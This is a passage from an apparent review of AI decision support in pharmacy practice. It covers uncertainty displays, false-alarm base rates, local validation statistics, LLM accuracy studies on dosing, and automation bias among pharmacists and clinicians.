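The team's two papers draw opposite conclusions about the histogram from the same experiment. The main paper favours it because pharmacists who saw it released fewer wrong drugs. Tsai and colleagues favour the simpler display because the histogram may overload people during a simple task. They found that pharmacists looked at the bottle for longer with the histogram, whereas the main paper found that they made decisions faster. These results are hard to reconcile, although Tsai and colleagues compared median viewing times after removing outliers and the main paper compared average decision times.

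### How strong the evidence is

The most important safety claim rests on very few decisions. According to the main paper, the histogram protected pharmacists when the AI approved the wrong drug. Those who saw it rejected the drug 83.3% of the time, compared with 76.7% for those who saw only checkmarks. Each group had 15 pharmacists who each saw two such bottles, so the percentages represent 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 14 percentage points worse with the histogram to 27 points better.

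It is also unclear how the histogram could have helped with those two bottles. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) reports that the histogram showed high certainty when the AI approved the wrong drug. It also showed a solid green bar for all 60 correct approvals, so a pharmacist could not have used it to tell the wrong bottles from the correct ones. The main paper suggests that the histogram made people more cautious in general, which would fit their extra rejections of correct bottles that the AI had approved. But the same group also accepted more of the correct bottles that the AI had rejected, so general caution does not explain all the results.

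The better result for the 22 correct rejections is firmer because it is based on 330 decisions per group. But the two groups were made up of different people. Those with the histogram were younger (36 on average, compared with 43), and only one had worked for more than 20 years, compared with five in the other group. With 15 people in each group, a few quick or careful pharmacists could account for much of the difference in speed or accuracy.

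The evidence that the histogram increased trust is weaker than it first appears. Pharmacists rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100 after every aided check, and their final ratings were higher with the histogram (P = .04). But the researchers used a one-sided test, which looks only for the increase they had predicted. A two-sided test, which also looks for a decrease, would give a P value of about .07, above the usual limit of .05. A decrease was quite possible, because showing the AI's uncertainty could reduce trust. Average trust over the whole block was 76.9 with the histogram and 70.3 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

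After each aided check, the experiment also showed pharmacists whether the bottle had been filled correctly, so they could learn within minutes when the AI tended to be wrong. Pharmacists rarely get this feedback at work, where an error may be discovered days later, when a patient notices an unfamiliar tablet, or never. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that feedback on results generally raised trust and performance over time. A histogram that worked well with constant feedback might therefore be less useful without it.

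### Why an error costs more trust than a success earns

Kim, Marshall and colleagues describe the larger falls in trust after errors as a negativity bias, but some of the difference may be ordinary learning. Suppose a pharmacist's impression of the AI is equivalent to having seen it get nine out of ten answers right. Another right answer makes the record 10 out of 11 and raises her estimate of its accuracy from 90% to 91%, while an error makes it 9 out of 11 and lowers her estimate to 82%. The fall is about nine times the rise, even though she gives each answer the same weight, because she already expected the AI to be right.

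Trust also depends on the consequences of an error. It fell more when the AI approved the wrong drug than when it rejected the right one. One pharmacist minded the false alarms less, believing that "AI should be there as a cautionary tool".

An error can look worse when the system seemed certain. After a wrong approval, trust fell more with the histogram, probably because the plot had shown high certainty. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found the same effect in a general study of AI users. As few as five confident errors reduced their trust in later interactions. When the errors affected only one type of question, users lost trust in the system mainly for that type. This is sensible, and a pharmacist might likewise learn to doubt the AI on small white tablets but not on red capsules.

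*Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment with 50 pharmacists, shows that the fall in trust also depends on whether the AI's error contradicts the pharmacist. One version of the AI interrupted only when it disagreed with a decision. Trust fell about seven points more when this version wrongly challenged a pharmacist who had accepted a correct bottle than when both made the same mistake and the AI did not interrupt.

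In the 2023 experiment, trust sometimes fell even when the AI was right. After the AI correctly rejected a misfilled bottle, trust rose among pharmacists who saw only checkmarks but fell among those who also saw the histogram. The histogram was widely spread in 16 of these 22 cases. Kim, Marshall and colleagues suggest that the spread made pharmacists doubt the AI's ability.

The cause may be that the histogram showed how certain the AI was about the drug's identity, while the pharmacist needed to know whether the tablet matched the label. Suppose the label says drug A, and the network gives a 50% probability to drug B, 49% to a similar-looking drug C and 1% to drug A. That is a 99% probability that the drug is not the one on the label, but a histogram of the probabilities for drug B would make this well-founded rejection look uncertain. A better display would show the probability that the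 drug matches the label.

### Why half the alarms from an accurate system can be false

In the experiment, 24% of the bottles held the wrong drug. Misfills are much rarer in practice. The main paper cites a dispensing error rate of 1.5%, or 15 in 1,000 prescriptions. Suppose the AI works at its full accuracy of 98.46% for both correct and misfilled bottles.

| | AI rejects | AI approves | Total |
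|---|---|---|---|
| Misfilled bottles | 14.8 | 0.2 | 15 |
| Correct bottles | 15.2 | 969.8 | 985 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

About half of the 30 alarms are false. The AI wrongly flags only 1.54% of correct bottles, but there are so many correct bottles that it raises about as many false alarms as it catches misfills.

The odds give the same result. Before the AI checks a bottle, the odds of a misfill are 15 to 985, or about 1 to 66. An alarm is 64 times as likely for a misfilled bottle as for a correct one (98.46 ÷ 1.54), so it raises the odds to about 1 to 1. This means an alarm raises the chance of a misfill from 1.5% to 49%, which makes it informative even though about half of alarms are wrong.

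This is easily enough to justify a second look. If releasing the wrong drug does 200 times as much harm as a needless recheck, a recheck is worthwhile whenever the chance of a misfill exceeds 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. An average American community pharmacy dispenses about 1,215 prescriptions a week, so it would get about 36 alarms a week, half of them false. A department should tell its pharmacists to expect this before they start using the system. Otherwise, a pharmacist who has heard that the AI is 98% accurate may conclude after a few false alarms that it is broken.

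The share of false alarms depends heavily on how common misfills are:

| Misfills per 1,000 bottles | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9 | 15.3 | 76% |
| 15 | 14.8 | 15.2 | 51% |
| 24 | 23.6 | 15.0 | 39% |
| 240, as in the experiment | 236.3 | 11.7 | 5% |

The true rate is uncertain. Tsai and colleagues cite a different review that found 2.4 errors per 100 prescriptions, and both figures include mistakes other than a wrong tablet. The assumption of equal accuracy is also rough. The AI misses a misfill only if it mistakes the tablet for the drug named on the label, which should be rare unless the two look alike. In the images that Kim, Rowell and colleagues used, 93% of the AI's errors confused drugs of the same colour and shape. But pharmacists also find similar tablets hard to tell apart.

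The histogram is also harder to justify when misfills are rare. Suppose pharmacists made each kind of error at the same rate as in the experiment, but with 15 misfills per 1,000 bottles and the AI at full accuracy. For every 1,000 bottles, the histogram would stop less than one additional wrong drug and lead pharmacists to reject about 49 more correct ones. Pharmacists who rarely see a misfill would probably reject fewer bottles than that. Still, a display that looks worthwhile when a quarter of the bottles are wrong needs another test at a realistic misfill rate.

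Calibration also depends on the misfill rate. In a test set with 24% misfills, an alarm from this AI would be right 95% of the time, so "95% certain" would be an accurate label. In the pharmacy with 15 misfills per 1,000, the same alarm would be right 49% of the time. The supplier has to adjust the stated certainty to the misfill rate where the system will be used.

### Certainty in language models

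An LLM's certainty is harder to show because one answer may contain several claims. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) lists three common ways to estimate it: asking the model to state its certainty as a percentage, using the probability it gave to each word, or asking the same question repeatedly and comparing the answers.

All three measures have weaknesses when used for dosing. A confidence percentage stated by an LLM is generated text like the rest of its answer, and LLMs tend to be overconfident. Word probabilities measure how predictable the wording was. If a model could equally well have written "1 g" or "1,000 mg", each version may get a low probability even though the dose is the same. Asking the same question several times comes closest to the Michigan method, and a pharmacist can compare the answers without special software. When Hambrick and colleagues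 got widely different daily doses from the same prompt, the variation was a warning. Consistent answers are less informative, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

Villavicencio and colleagues tested three ways of showing an AI's certainty on 192 people without medical jobs. Each person judged eight answers to hard medical questions, four of which were wrong. The answers came from gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model. One group saw a certainty percentage for the whole answer, another saw one for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw uncertain words shaded red. A fourth group saw no certainty information. Everyone could open links or search the web.

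No display improved accuracy. The group without certainty information answered 65.7% of questions correctly, and the other groups 61.7% to 64.8%, but these differences could be due to chance. But the displays did change behaviour. Word shading raised agreement with the LLM from 67.4% to 73.0%, with no clear evidence that the extra agreement was with correct answers. The percentages for each step made people check less. They opened links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without certainty information. Seeing detailed doubts may have made them think someone had already checked the answer.

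Pharmacists know far more about medicines than these participants, so they might use the same displays better. But they can still rely on certainty information instead of checking. If the LLM's percentages are too high, pharmacists will skip the checks they most need.

A good LLM should become less certain when a prescription lacks essential information. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) tested medical LLMs on multiple-choice questions with key details removed. Giving the models the option to decline to answer affected their uncertainty much more than removing the details did. *When Confidence Fails* (2026), a study of overconfidence in LLMs, instead adds wording that hints at incomplete information but leaves the clinical facts and the right answer unchanged. A model that stays confident in that test may be right to, because it still has all the information it needs. Removing the patient's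 creatinine level is a clearer test for a dosing tool, because a careful pharmacist would be less sure of the dose without it. The tool should also have an explicit option to decline to recommend a dose.

### Systems that withhold uncertain advice

A system can also withhold its advice when its certainty is too low, which researchers call selective prediction. The department has to choose the cut-off, and *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a way to do so using past cases. The software counts the errors among the answers that each possible cut-off would release, and allows for the chance that a small sample understates the error rate. It then picks the least strict cut-off that keeps errors within the department's limit.

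For example, 3 of 300 answers released at one cut-off might be wrong. The observed error rate is 1%, but the true rate could be as high as about 2.6%, with 95% confidence. A department with a limit of 3% could use this cut-off, while one with a limit of 2% would have to withhold more answers or test more cases. The guarantee covers only the average across patients like those in the sample, so errors could still be common in a small group, such as children on dialysis.

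Withholding advice seems safe if pharmacists then decide as they would have without the system. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found that clinicians do not quite do this. The researchers asked 259 American hospital clinicians, mostly doctors, to treat patients with acute breathing failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination, and each condition needs its own drug treatment. The AI gave a separate prediction for each condition. One group saw all the predictions, while the other saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few right ones.

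| Decisions where the AI's prediction was doubtful | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed ones. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient did not have the condition, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to the other conditions. In an exploratory analysis, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. That difference may reflect experience, but the experienced group also included more doctors and older clinicians.

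The experiment's design favored the idea, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold. A real system would have only its own estimate of certainty, so it would still show some errors that it had rated as certain. On the other hand, the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the rise in missed treatments.

The same misreading could easily happen in a pharmacy. If software is meant to check a prescription for three risks but clears two and leaves the third blank, a busy pharmacist may assume all three are fine. A message such as "Kidney dose not checked: creatinine is four days old" would be harder to mistake for approval and would show her what to look up. Nobody appears to have tested such wording with pharmacists, so a department should try it on cases where the unchecked risk is real and count how many its pharmacists miss.

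## Proving the system's accuracy before asking for trust

Explanations and certainty figures help a pharmacist judge one recommendation at a time. A department deciding whether to use a system needs to know how often the advice has been right for patients like its own. Some critics of explanations in medical AI argue that this record should be the main basis for trust.

### The comparison with drugs

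Some people argue that pharmacists should accept an opaque model that recommends doses if it has been shown to work, because they accept medicines on the same basis. Doctors gave aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for more than half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Pharmacists dispense both because trials and long use have shown what they do.

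Plausible explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that it did not. Researchers hoped that high doses of beta-carotene would protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but in the trial, people who took it were more likely to develop the disease and to die than those in the comparison group.

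Clinicians cannot always explain their own decisions either. An experienced pharmacist may feel that a dose is too high but find a reason only when a colleague asks, and that reason may not be what prompted her doubt.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion because they consider the failures of explanation methods a problem for decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation instead, and caution against requiring explainability for clinical use. Internal validation tests a model on patients from the same source as its training data, and external validation tests it on patients from elsewhere. Good internal results may not carry over to other patients. The warfarin model, for example, beat doctors in internal testing but did no better than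 they did on outside data.

Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and a department should likewise accept a model only for the decision it was tested on. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. The prediction was accurate because hospitals usually sent those patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the score to decide who could go home would have taken away the treatment that lowered their risk.

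Supporters of readable models cite this case to argue that people need to see inside a model to notice such a pattern. Supporters of validation reply that the model answered one question correctly, and that the mistake would be using it to answer another. Dosing software could go wrong in the same way. If a model learned from patients whose pharmacists adjusted the dose every day, its predictions of vancomycin levels may be accurate only while pharmacists keep making those adjustments.

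### What a good average leaves open

The main objection to relying on proof of accuracy alone is that a pharmacist treats one patient at a time. Suppose a system is right for 96% of patients who aren't on dialysis but only 60% of those who are, and dialysis patients make up 2% of the total. Its overall accuracy is 0.98 × 96 + 0.02 × 60, or about 95%. A pharmacist who relied on that figure when treating a dialysis patient would greatly overestimate the chance that the system's recommendation was right.

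Drug trials also report averages, so clinicians have always had to judge whether a result applies to their patient. Software adds a difficulty because, unlike the contents of a lithium tablet, which are the same next year and in the next hospital, a model's output can change when the supplier updates it, the laboratory changes a test, or a data connection fails.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, a reply to critics published in *The Hastings Center Report*, accepts that explanations added to an opaque model only approximate its reasoning. It argues that they can still improve users' working understanding of the model, make clinicians and AI more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions. Experiments so far give only mixed support to the claim that these explanations improve accuracy.

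The two positions are easier to reconcile in pharmacy practice. Validation can show that a system recommends doses well for adults with stable kidney function. But the pharmacist still has to decide whether a particular patient belongs to that group, and for that she needs to see the creatinine results the system used and their dates.

### How accurate language models are on drug questions

LLMs are hard to validate because suppliers replace them so quickly. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to a pharmacist's daily work. Six pharmacists from two hospitals looked for prescribing errors in fictional patients' cases, sometimes with an LLM's review of the case and sometimes without. The 40 cases covered 16 specialties and contained 91 errors, which the researchers adapted from their own hospital's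 records. An expert panel judged that 29 of these errors could cause serious harm. An answer counted as correct if the pharmacist identified the drug concerned and proposed an acceptable action that put the patient at no significant risk.

The researchers chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet after comparing five models available at the time. With its help, pharmacists found 61% of the problems, compared with 46% without it. The model alone found 52% of the errors that could cause serious harm. Pharmacists using it found 66% of them, about one and a half times as many as pharmacists working without it.

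These results are promising but weak. The differences in overall accuracy between the pharmacist, the LLM, and the two together could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). The errors also came from reports that pharmacists had filed, so the test left out the kind of error that pharmacists tend to miss, where a second reader might help most.

Pharmacists were worse at identifying inappropriate dosing regimens with the LLM's help, catching 43% of them compared with 52% unaided. Ong and colleagues suggest this is because dosing practice varies between regions and hospitals, and the model was not trained on curated, up-to-date dosing guidelines. Giving Claude the hospital's own guidelines and drug monographs to search did not raise its overall accuracy, which was 49% with these documents and 51% without them.

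In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, Chase, Most and colleagues (2025) asked four LLMs to write complete medication plans for seven fictional intensive care patients. Seven critical care pharmacists then reviewed every plan without knowing which model had written it. They identified life-threatening recommendations in 16.3% to 57.1% of their reviews, depending on the model. Each of these widely quoted percentages is a share of 49 reviews that covered only seven plans.

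| Model, tested in autumn 2023 | Reviews reporting a life-threatening recommendation (of 49) | Plans with at least one such report (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8 (16.3%) | 3 |
| Llama-2-70b | 14 (28.6%) | 6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19 (38.8%) | 7 |
| Claude-2 | 28 (57.1%) | 7 |

In a study published in November 2025, one of the four models tested recommended 250 mL of highly concentrated salt solution for a patient with raised pressure in the skull, when the usual dose is 30 mL. The models also tended to continue whatever drugs the patient was already taking, including some without a clear indication. All four models were about two years old by then, so the study's percentages are out of date, but the errors it found are still useful things to test for.

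Newer models do much better on exam questions. In *Human-Level and Beyond*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025) used clinical pharmacist training textbooks to build RxBench, a benchmark of 2,259 questions covering 14 types of prescription error. They tested 18 models and gave 100 of the questions to 27 pharmacists in three Chinese hospitals. On questions with one right option, Grok 4 scored 94% and the most senior pharmacists scored 90%. On short-answer questions, which asked for the error and a remedy, the best model, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.43 out of 1, compared with 0.32 for the senior pharmacists.

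The pharmacists sat a two-hour exam without reference books, which is not how they work. The short-answer marking was also harsh, since misclassifying the error scored zero even if the proposed remedy was right. The results therefore don't show that these models review prescriptions better than pharmacists do on a ward. But pharmacists did prove an imperfect standard, so a department should compare a system with how well its own staff perform rather than with perfection.

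Newer evidence, from 2026, often omits which version researchers tested. Pharmacy Times' *AI and Drug Information* (2026) summarises two studies. In one, pharmacists' answers to 30 drug questions scored higher than those of all five chatbots, including OpenEvidence, a tool built for clinicians. In the other, OpenEvidence gave correct dosing advice on long-acting antipsychotic injections 95% of the time and ChatGPT 40%. OpenEvidence made one error, so there were probably only 20 questions. With so few, OpenEvidence's true accuracy could be as low as about 75%.

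Another recent test covered patients' questions about respiratory illness, not advice to pharmacists. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, major safety errors appeared in 5 of 150 answers from ChatGPT-5.5, 9 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 15 from Grok 4.1. The lowest rate was 3.3%, with a margin of error from roughly 1% to 8%. That might be tolerable if a pharmacist checks every answer, but not if the tool acts on its own.

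Zhang, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Risks to Patients Associated with Using Artificial Intelligence Tools*, found 272 publications that mentioned risks to patients from AI in pharmacy practice. Of these, 196 mentioned inaccuracy, but only 18 made risk their main subject, so the wider literature is less helpful than its size suggests.

### Why a good benchmark score may not carry over to a ward

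Benchmark questions usually contain every fact needed to answer them, but patient records are often incomplete. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a patient taking an ACE inhibitor, a drug that lowers blood pressure. A model given only today's normal reading cannot determine how much the drug has changed the patient's blood pressure, because it lacks the reading from before treatment. On a ward, the patient's weight may be a guess, an allergy may be in a scanned letter, and the last dose may have been given in the operating theatre and not yet recorded.

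Accuracy scores also depend on the form of the question. Grok 4 scored 94% when it could choose from a list of options and 0.39 out of 1 when it had to find the error and write the remedy. The two scales are not directly comparable, but the second task is closer to work on a ward, where there is no list of options. Serious errors are probably also rarer on a ward than in a textbook, so a larger share of the alarms would be false, as in the bottle check.

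Models can also learn patterns specific to a benchmark. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a mid-performing model, on about 2,500 additional cases from pharmacy training material, its short-answer score rose by nearly 30%. The model may have become better at reviewing prescriptions, better at writing the kind of answers found in such textbooks, or both. A general LLM's original training data may even have included published textbook cases.

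Finally, a benchmark tests the system alone, but its effect on patients depends on what clinicians do with its advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at 16 Kenyan clinics that assigned 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without an LLM assistant. Independent reviewers rated the assisted group's treatment plans more highly, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in that group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with the assistant, but the difference could be due to chance.

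Experts rated 918 of 1,000 outputs that accompanied the assistant's most severe alerts as definitely or mostly safe, and 42 as somewhat unsafe or worse. Yet they judged the clinicians' response to the advice unjustified in 716 of those encounters. Pharmacists with more training might have used the advice better. The trial was too small to detect rare harms, and the researchers estimate that doing so would take more than 100,000 patients. Few hospitals could run a trial that large, but any department can check whether the advice is right for its own patients.

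### Setting up a local validation

Local validation means testing the system on the department's own patients before anyone relies on it. It should begin with a written statement of the system's intended use, such as "first vancomycin dose for adults who are not on dialysis".

The department then needs two sets of cases. The first, a run of consecutive patients, shows how the system would perform in ordinary work, including how many needless alarms it would raise. The second concentrates on rare but dangerous situations, such as severe obesity or rapidly failing kidneys. The results should stay separate, because adding difficult cases to the ordinary ones would distort the everyday error rate. Each case should contain only what was in the record when the pharmacist had to decide. Including a blood level from the next day, for example, would give the system information it won't have in practice.

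At least two experts should decide the right answer to each case before they see the system's answer, since seeing it can change their opinion, as may have happened in Montréal. Ong and colleagues had a pharmacist and a doctor grade every case, with a third expert to resolve disagreements. For doses, the experts should agree on an acceptable range, because two sensible pharmacists may choose 1,000 mg and 1,250 mg.

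Even specialists will disagree about how dangerous a recommendation is. In the intensive care study, the seven pharmacists reported a life-threatening recommendation from GPT-4 eight times. All eight reports came from three plans, which the pharmacists had reviewed 21 times in total. On average, most of the panel saw no life-threatening recommendation in plans that a colleague considered potentially fatal. A department should keep disputed cases and report them separately, because dropping them would remove the hardest part of the test.

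The next step is a silent run, in which the software makes recommendations from live patient data but the treating pharmacists do not see them. This can reveal faults that a test on tidy past cases would miss, such as a weight recorded in pounds or a laboratory result that arrives four hours late. Someone outside the treating team should review the output every day, because the system may detect a real danger that the ward has overlooked, and the test should not leave that patient at risk.

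The experts should then grade each error by the harm it could cause. *Safety in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how much a single accuracy figure can hide. The study tested ChatGPT and Gemini on how long before regional anaesthesia a patient should stop taking drugs that prevent blood clots. If a patient stops too late, an injection near the spine can cause serious bleeding.

| Answer compared with the 2025 guideline | ChatGPT | Gemini |
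|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 64% | 62% |
| Gap too short | 20% | 12% |
| Gap longer than necessary | 0% | 22% |
| No specific time given | 16% | 4% |

ChatGPT appears slightly more accurate than Gemini, but it gave the more dangerous kind of wrong answer more often and never erred on the side of caution. Gemini's longer gaps also carry a risk, because a patient who stops the drug early has less protection against clots. A hospital would have to weigh these two risks before choosing between the tools.

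### What 300 cases without a serious error prove

The system may still make serious errors even if the experts find none in a silent run of 300 patients, because a system with a low error rate can easily get through 300 cases by luck.

If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

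(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For 300 cases the bound is 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. As a check, 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049, so a system that makes a serious error in 1% of cases would pass this test about one time in 20.

| Cases with no serious error | True rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
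| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A hospital that gets 2,000 recommendations a month could therefore face up to 20 serious errors a month from a system that made none in testing. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 cases are too few to show that. If the experts find one serious error in the 300, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, that they resemble future patients, and that the experts notice every serious error. Three hundred orders from 40 patients are not independent, because a system that misjudges a patient's kidney function will probably repeat the mistake in that patient's next order.

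Whether a rate of 1% is acceptable depends on how often pharmacists make serious errors themselves. The department can estimate this by asking the experts to review the doses its pharmacists ordered for the same 300 patients, mixed with the system's doses and unlabelled. If the experts find four serious errors among the pharmacists' doses and none among the system's, that is some evidence in the system's favour, though with numbers this small the difference could still be due to chance.

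The department also needs to break down the results by patient group, which leaves far fewer patients in each group. If only 15 of the 300 patients were over 85, finding no errors among them would still be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 18%. (The shortcut gives 20% because it slightly overestimates the limit for small samples.) The department can add cases from that group, pool results with other hospitals that use the same system, or exclude these patients from the intended use until it has better evidence.

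### Repeating the test and showing the results

Accuracy results apply only to the model version tested, which researchers may be unable to identify. For *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, researchers sent a fixed prompt to GPT-5 through OpenAI's programming interface between 3 and 17 September 2025. They kept every setting constant but could not see the exact model identifier or tell whether OpenAI had revised the model during those two weeks.

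A department can detect unannounced changes to the system by rerunning a private set of cases every month and after any update the supplier announces. The experts only need to review the answers that have changed. If 12 of 300 doses differ from last month's, the review takes an afternoon. An LLM's answers can vary even without an update, so the department should first run the set several times on the same day to measure that variation.

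The department also needs new cases, perhaps 100 consecutive patients every six months, because the old ones won't reflect changes in the hospital, such as a new creatinine test or dosing guideline. It needs an extra round whenever practice changes.

The pharmacists who will use the system should see all these results, including the failures. A general assurance of good performance did not persuade most of the Mayo Clinic pharmacists. Detailed local figures might do better, though this needs testing. The department will still have to monitor what pharmacists do with the advice. An invented example might read: "Version 4.2 was tested in August on 300 consecutive adults at this hospital. It made no serious errors and nine moderate errors, six of them in patients with rising creatinine. It was not tested in patients on dialysis." A pharmacist who reads this can follow the system more readily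 for a stable patient, work out her own dose when creatinine is rising, and ignore the recommendation for a patient on dialysis.

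## Designing the pharmacist's review

Even a system that has passed local validation will sometimes give wrong advice, and hospitals rely on pharmacists to catch it. In human-in-the-loop review, the system makes a recommendation and a person decides whether to act on it. *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* points out that the term can mean either a quick click to acknowledge an alert or an independent assessment by someone with the authority to change the order.

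### What a reviewer needs

To catch a wrong dose, a pharmacist needs information from outside the system, time to use it, authority to refuse the advice, and a reason to look closely. All of these are easy to lose. A pharmacist who sees only the patient's weight as the system recorded it cannot tell that it is wrong. If accepting the advice takes one click and refusing it takes a phone call to a senior doctor, she will refuse only when she is very sure.

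Doctors in a simulated intensive care ward had all four, and they caught most of the dangerous advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of 38 doctors, 19 of whom also supplied the eye-tracking data described earlier. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, for a total of 228 trials. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. After revising or keeping each prescription, the doctors said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

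Doctors changed their prescriptions in 105 of the 228 trials (46%). They stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations also counts doctors who let the dose through but asked for a senior opinion. From these percentages, doctors stopped about 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, let about seven through but asked for a senior opinion, and let about six through without asking.

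The conditions favoured the doctors. They had no time pressure, and the researchers had told them nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively on patients. The unsafe doses were also extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the stopping rate. A vancomycin dose 30% too high would be harder to notice.

Stopping 29% of safe advice would also be a problem at realistic error rates. If 10 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, they would stop about eight of the unsafe ones and 287 of the safe ones. Some of those 287 refusals might be reasonable, because experts disagree about doses in sepsis. But staff who stopped about 35 safe doses for every unsafe one would probably start checking less carefully.

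Doctors wanted a second opinion from a colleague in 40% of trials before they saw the AI's advice and in 57% after they saw unsafe advice. Junior doctors asked for one far more often than senior doctors (70% compared with 28%). A pharmacist working alone at night has nobody to ask, so a department that relies on second opinions as a safeguard has to provide someone on call.

### How review becomes a formality

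Suppose a pharmacist reviews 60 recommendations in a shift and 1% of them are wrong. All 60 will be right on about 55% of her shifts (0.99⁶⁰), and on those shifts she could accept everything without looking and make no mistake. Checking each one for five minutes would take five hours. She saves most of that time by not checking and rarely sees any harm from it, particularly if nobody tells her about the errors she missed.

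*Guidance for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Community Pharmacy Practice* uses the term "human-on-the-loop" AI for a system in which the pharmacist is still responsible for the decision but agrees automatically because the system requires an approval. People also defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education by Liu, Han and colleagues (2026).

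A mammography experiment shows that long experience doesn't fully protect people from wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 27 radiologists assigned each of 50 mammograms to a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. For each image, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI system. The researchers first built up the system's credibility with 10 correct suggestions, according to Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?* Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

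| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* makes clear that these figures compare wrong advice with right advice, not with unaided reading. Right advice probably raised the figures in the first column, so the fall from 82.3% to 45.5% overstates the harm of wrong advice compared with having no AI. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers.

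Experience gave readers more protection against AI errors in a smaller study of brain scans. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 cases, with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings clear without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 clear both times. Experience may have helped more here because an aneurysm reader can inspect the marked spot directly, whereas a BI-RADS category is a judgement about the whole image. With only 30 readings per group, though, the result is uncertain.

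### What carries over to pharmacy

Although checking a bottle is quick, visual and repetitive, like reading mammograms, the Michigan pharmacists resisted wrong approvals much better than the radiologists resisted wrong categories. Across both displays, they rejected the wrong drug in 48 of the 60 decisions where the AI had approved it. They had a reference picture beside the tablets, so they could check the advice without relying on memory or interpretation. The mammography percentages therefore poorly predict how pharmacists will do on this task, but they are good evidence that skilled people can follow wrong advice even when they would be able to recognise the error.

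The intensive care simulation is closer to vancomycin dosing, since reviewers in both settings use the patient's record to judge a dose that experts may dispute. But a pharmacist often reviews orders at a computer, away from the patient and with other orders waiting, so she may catch fewer errors than the doctors in the simulation did.

In *Understanding how the use of AI decision support tools affect critical thinking*, Salim, Allen and colleagues (2023) gave ten written cases each to eight dispensers from accredited drug shops in Tanzania. The dispensers were not pharmacists, and their task was diagnosis. For each case, they chose one of four possible illnesses and then saw the answer of an "AI" that always disagreed. The "AI" picked at random from the other three answers and gave no reasons.

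The dispensers switched to the AI's answer in 20 of 80 cases (25%), but individual rates varied widely. One dispenser never switched. Another switched in seven of ten cases according to the results table, or 80% according to the text, and accounted for about a third of all switches. Dispensers switched more often for illnesses they rarely saw in their shops.

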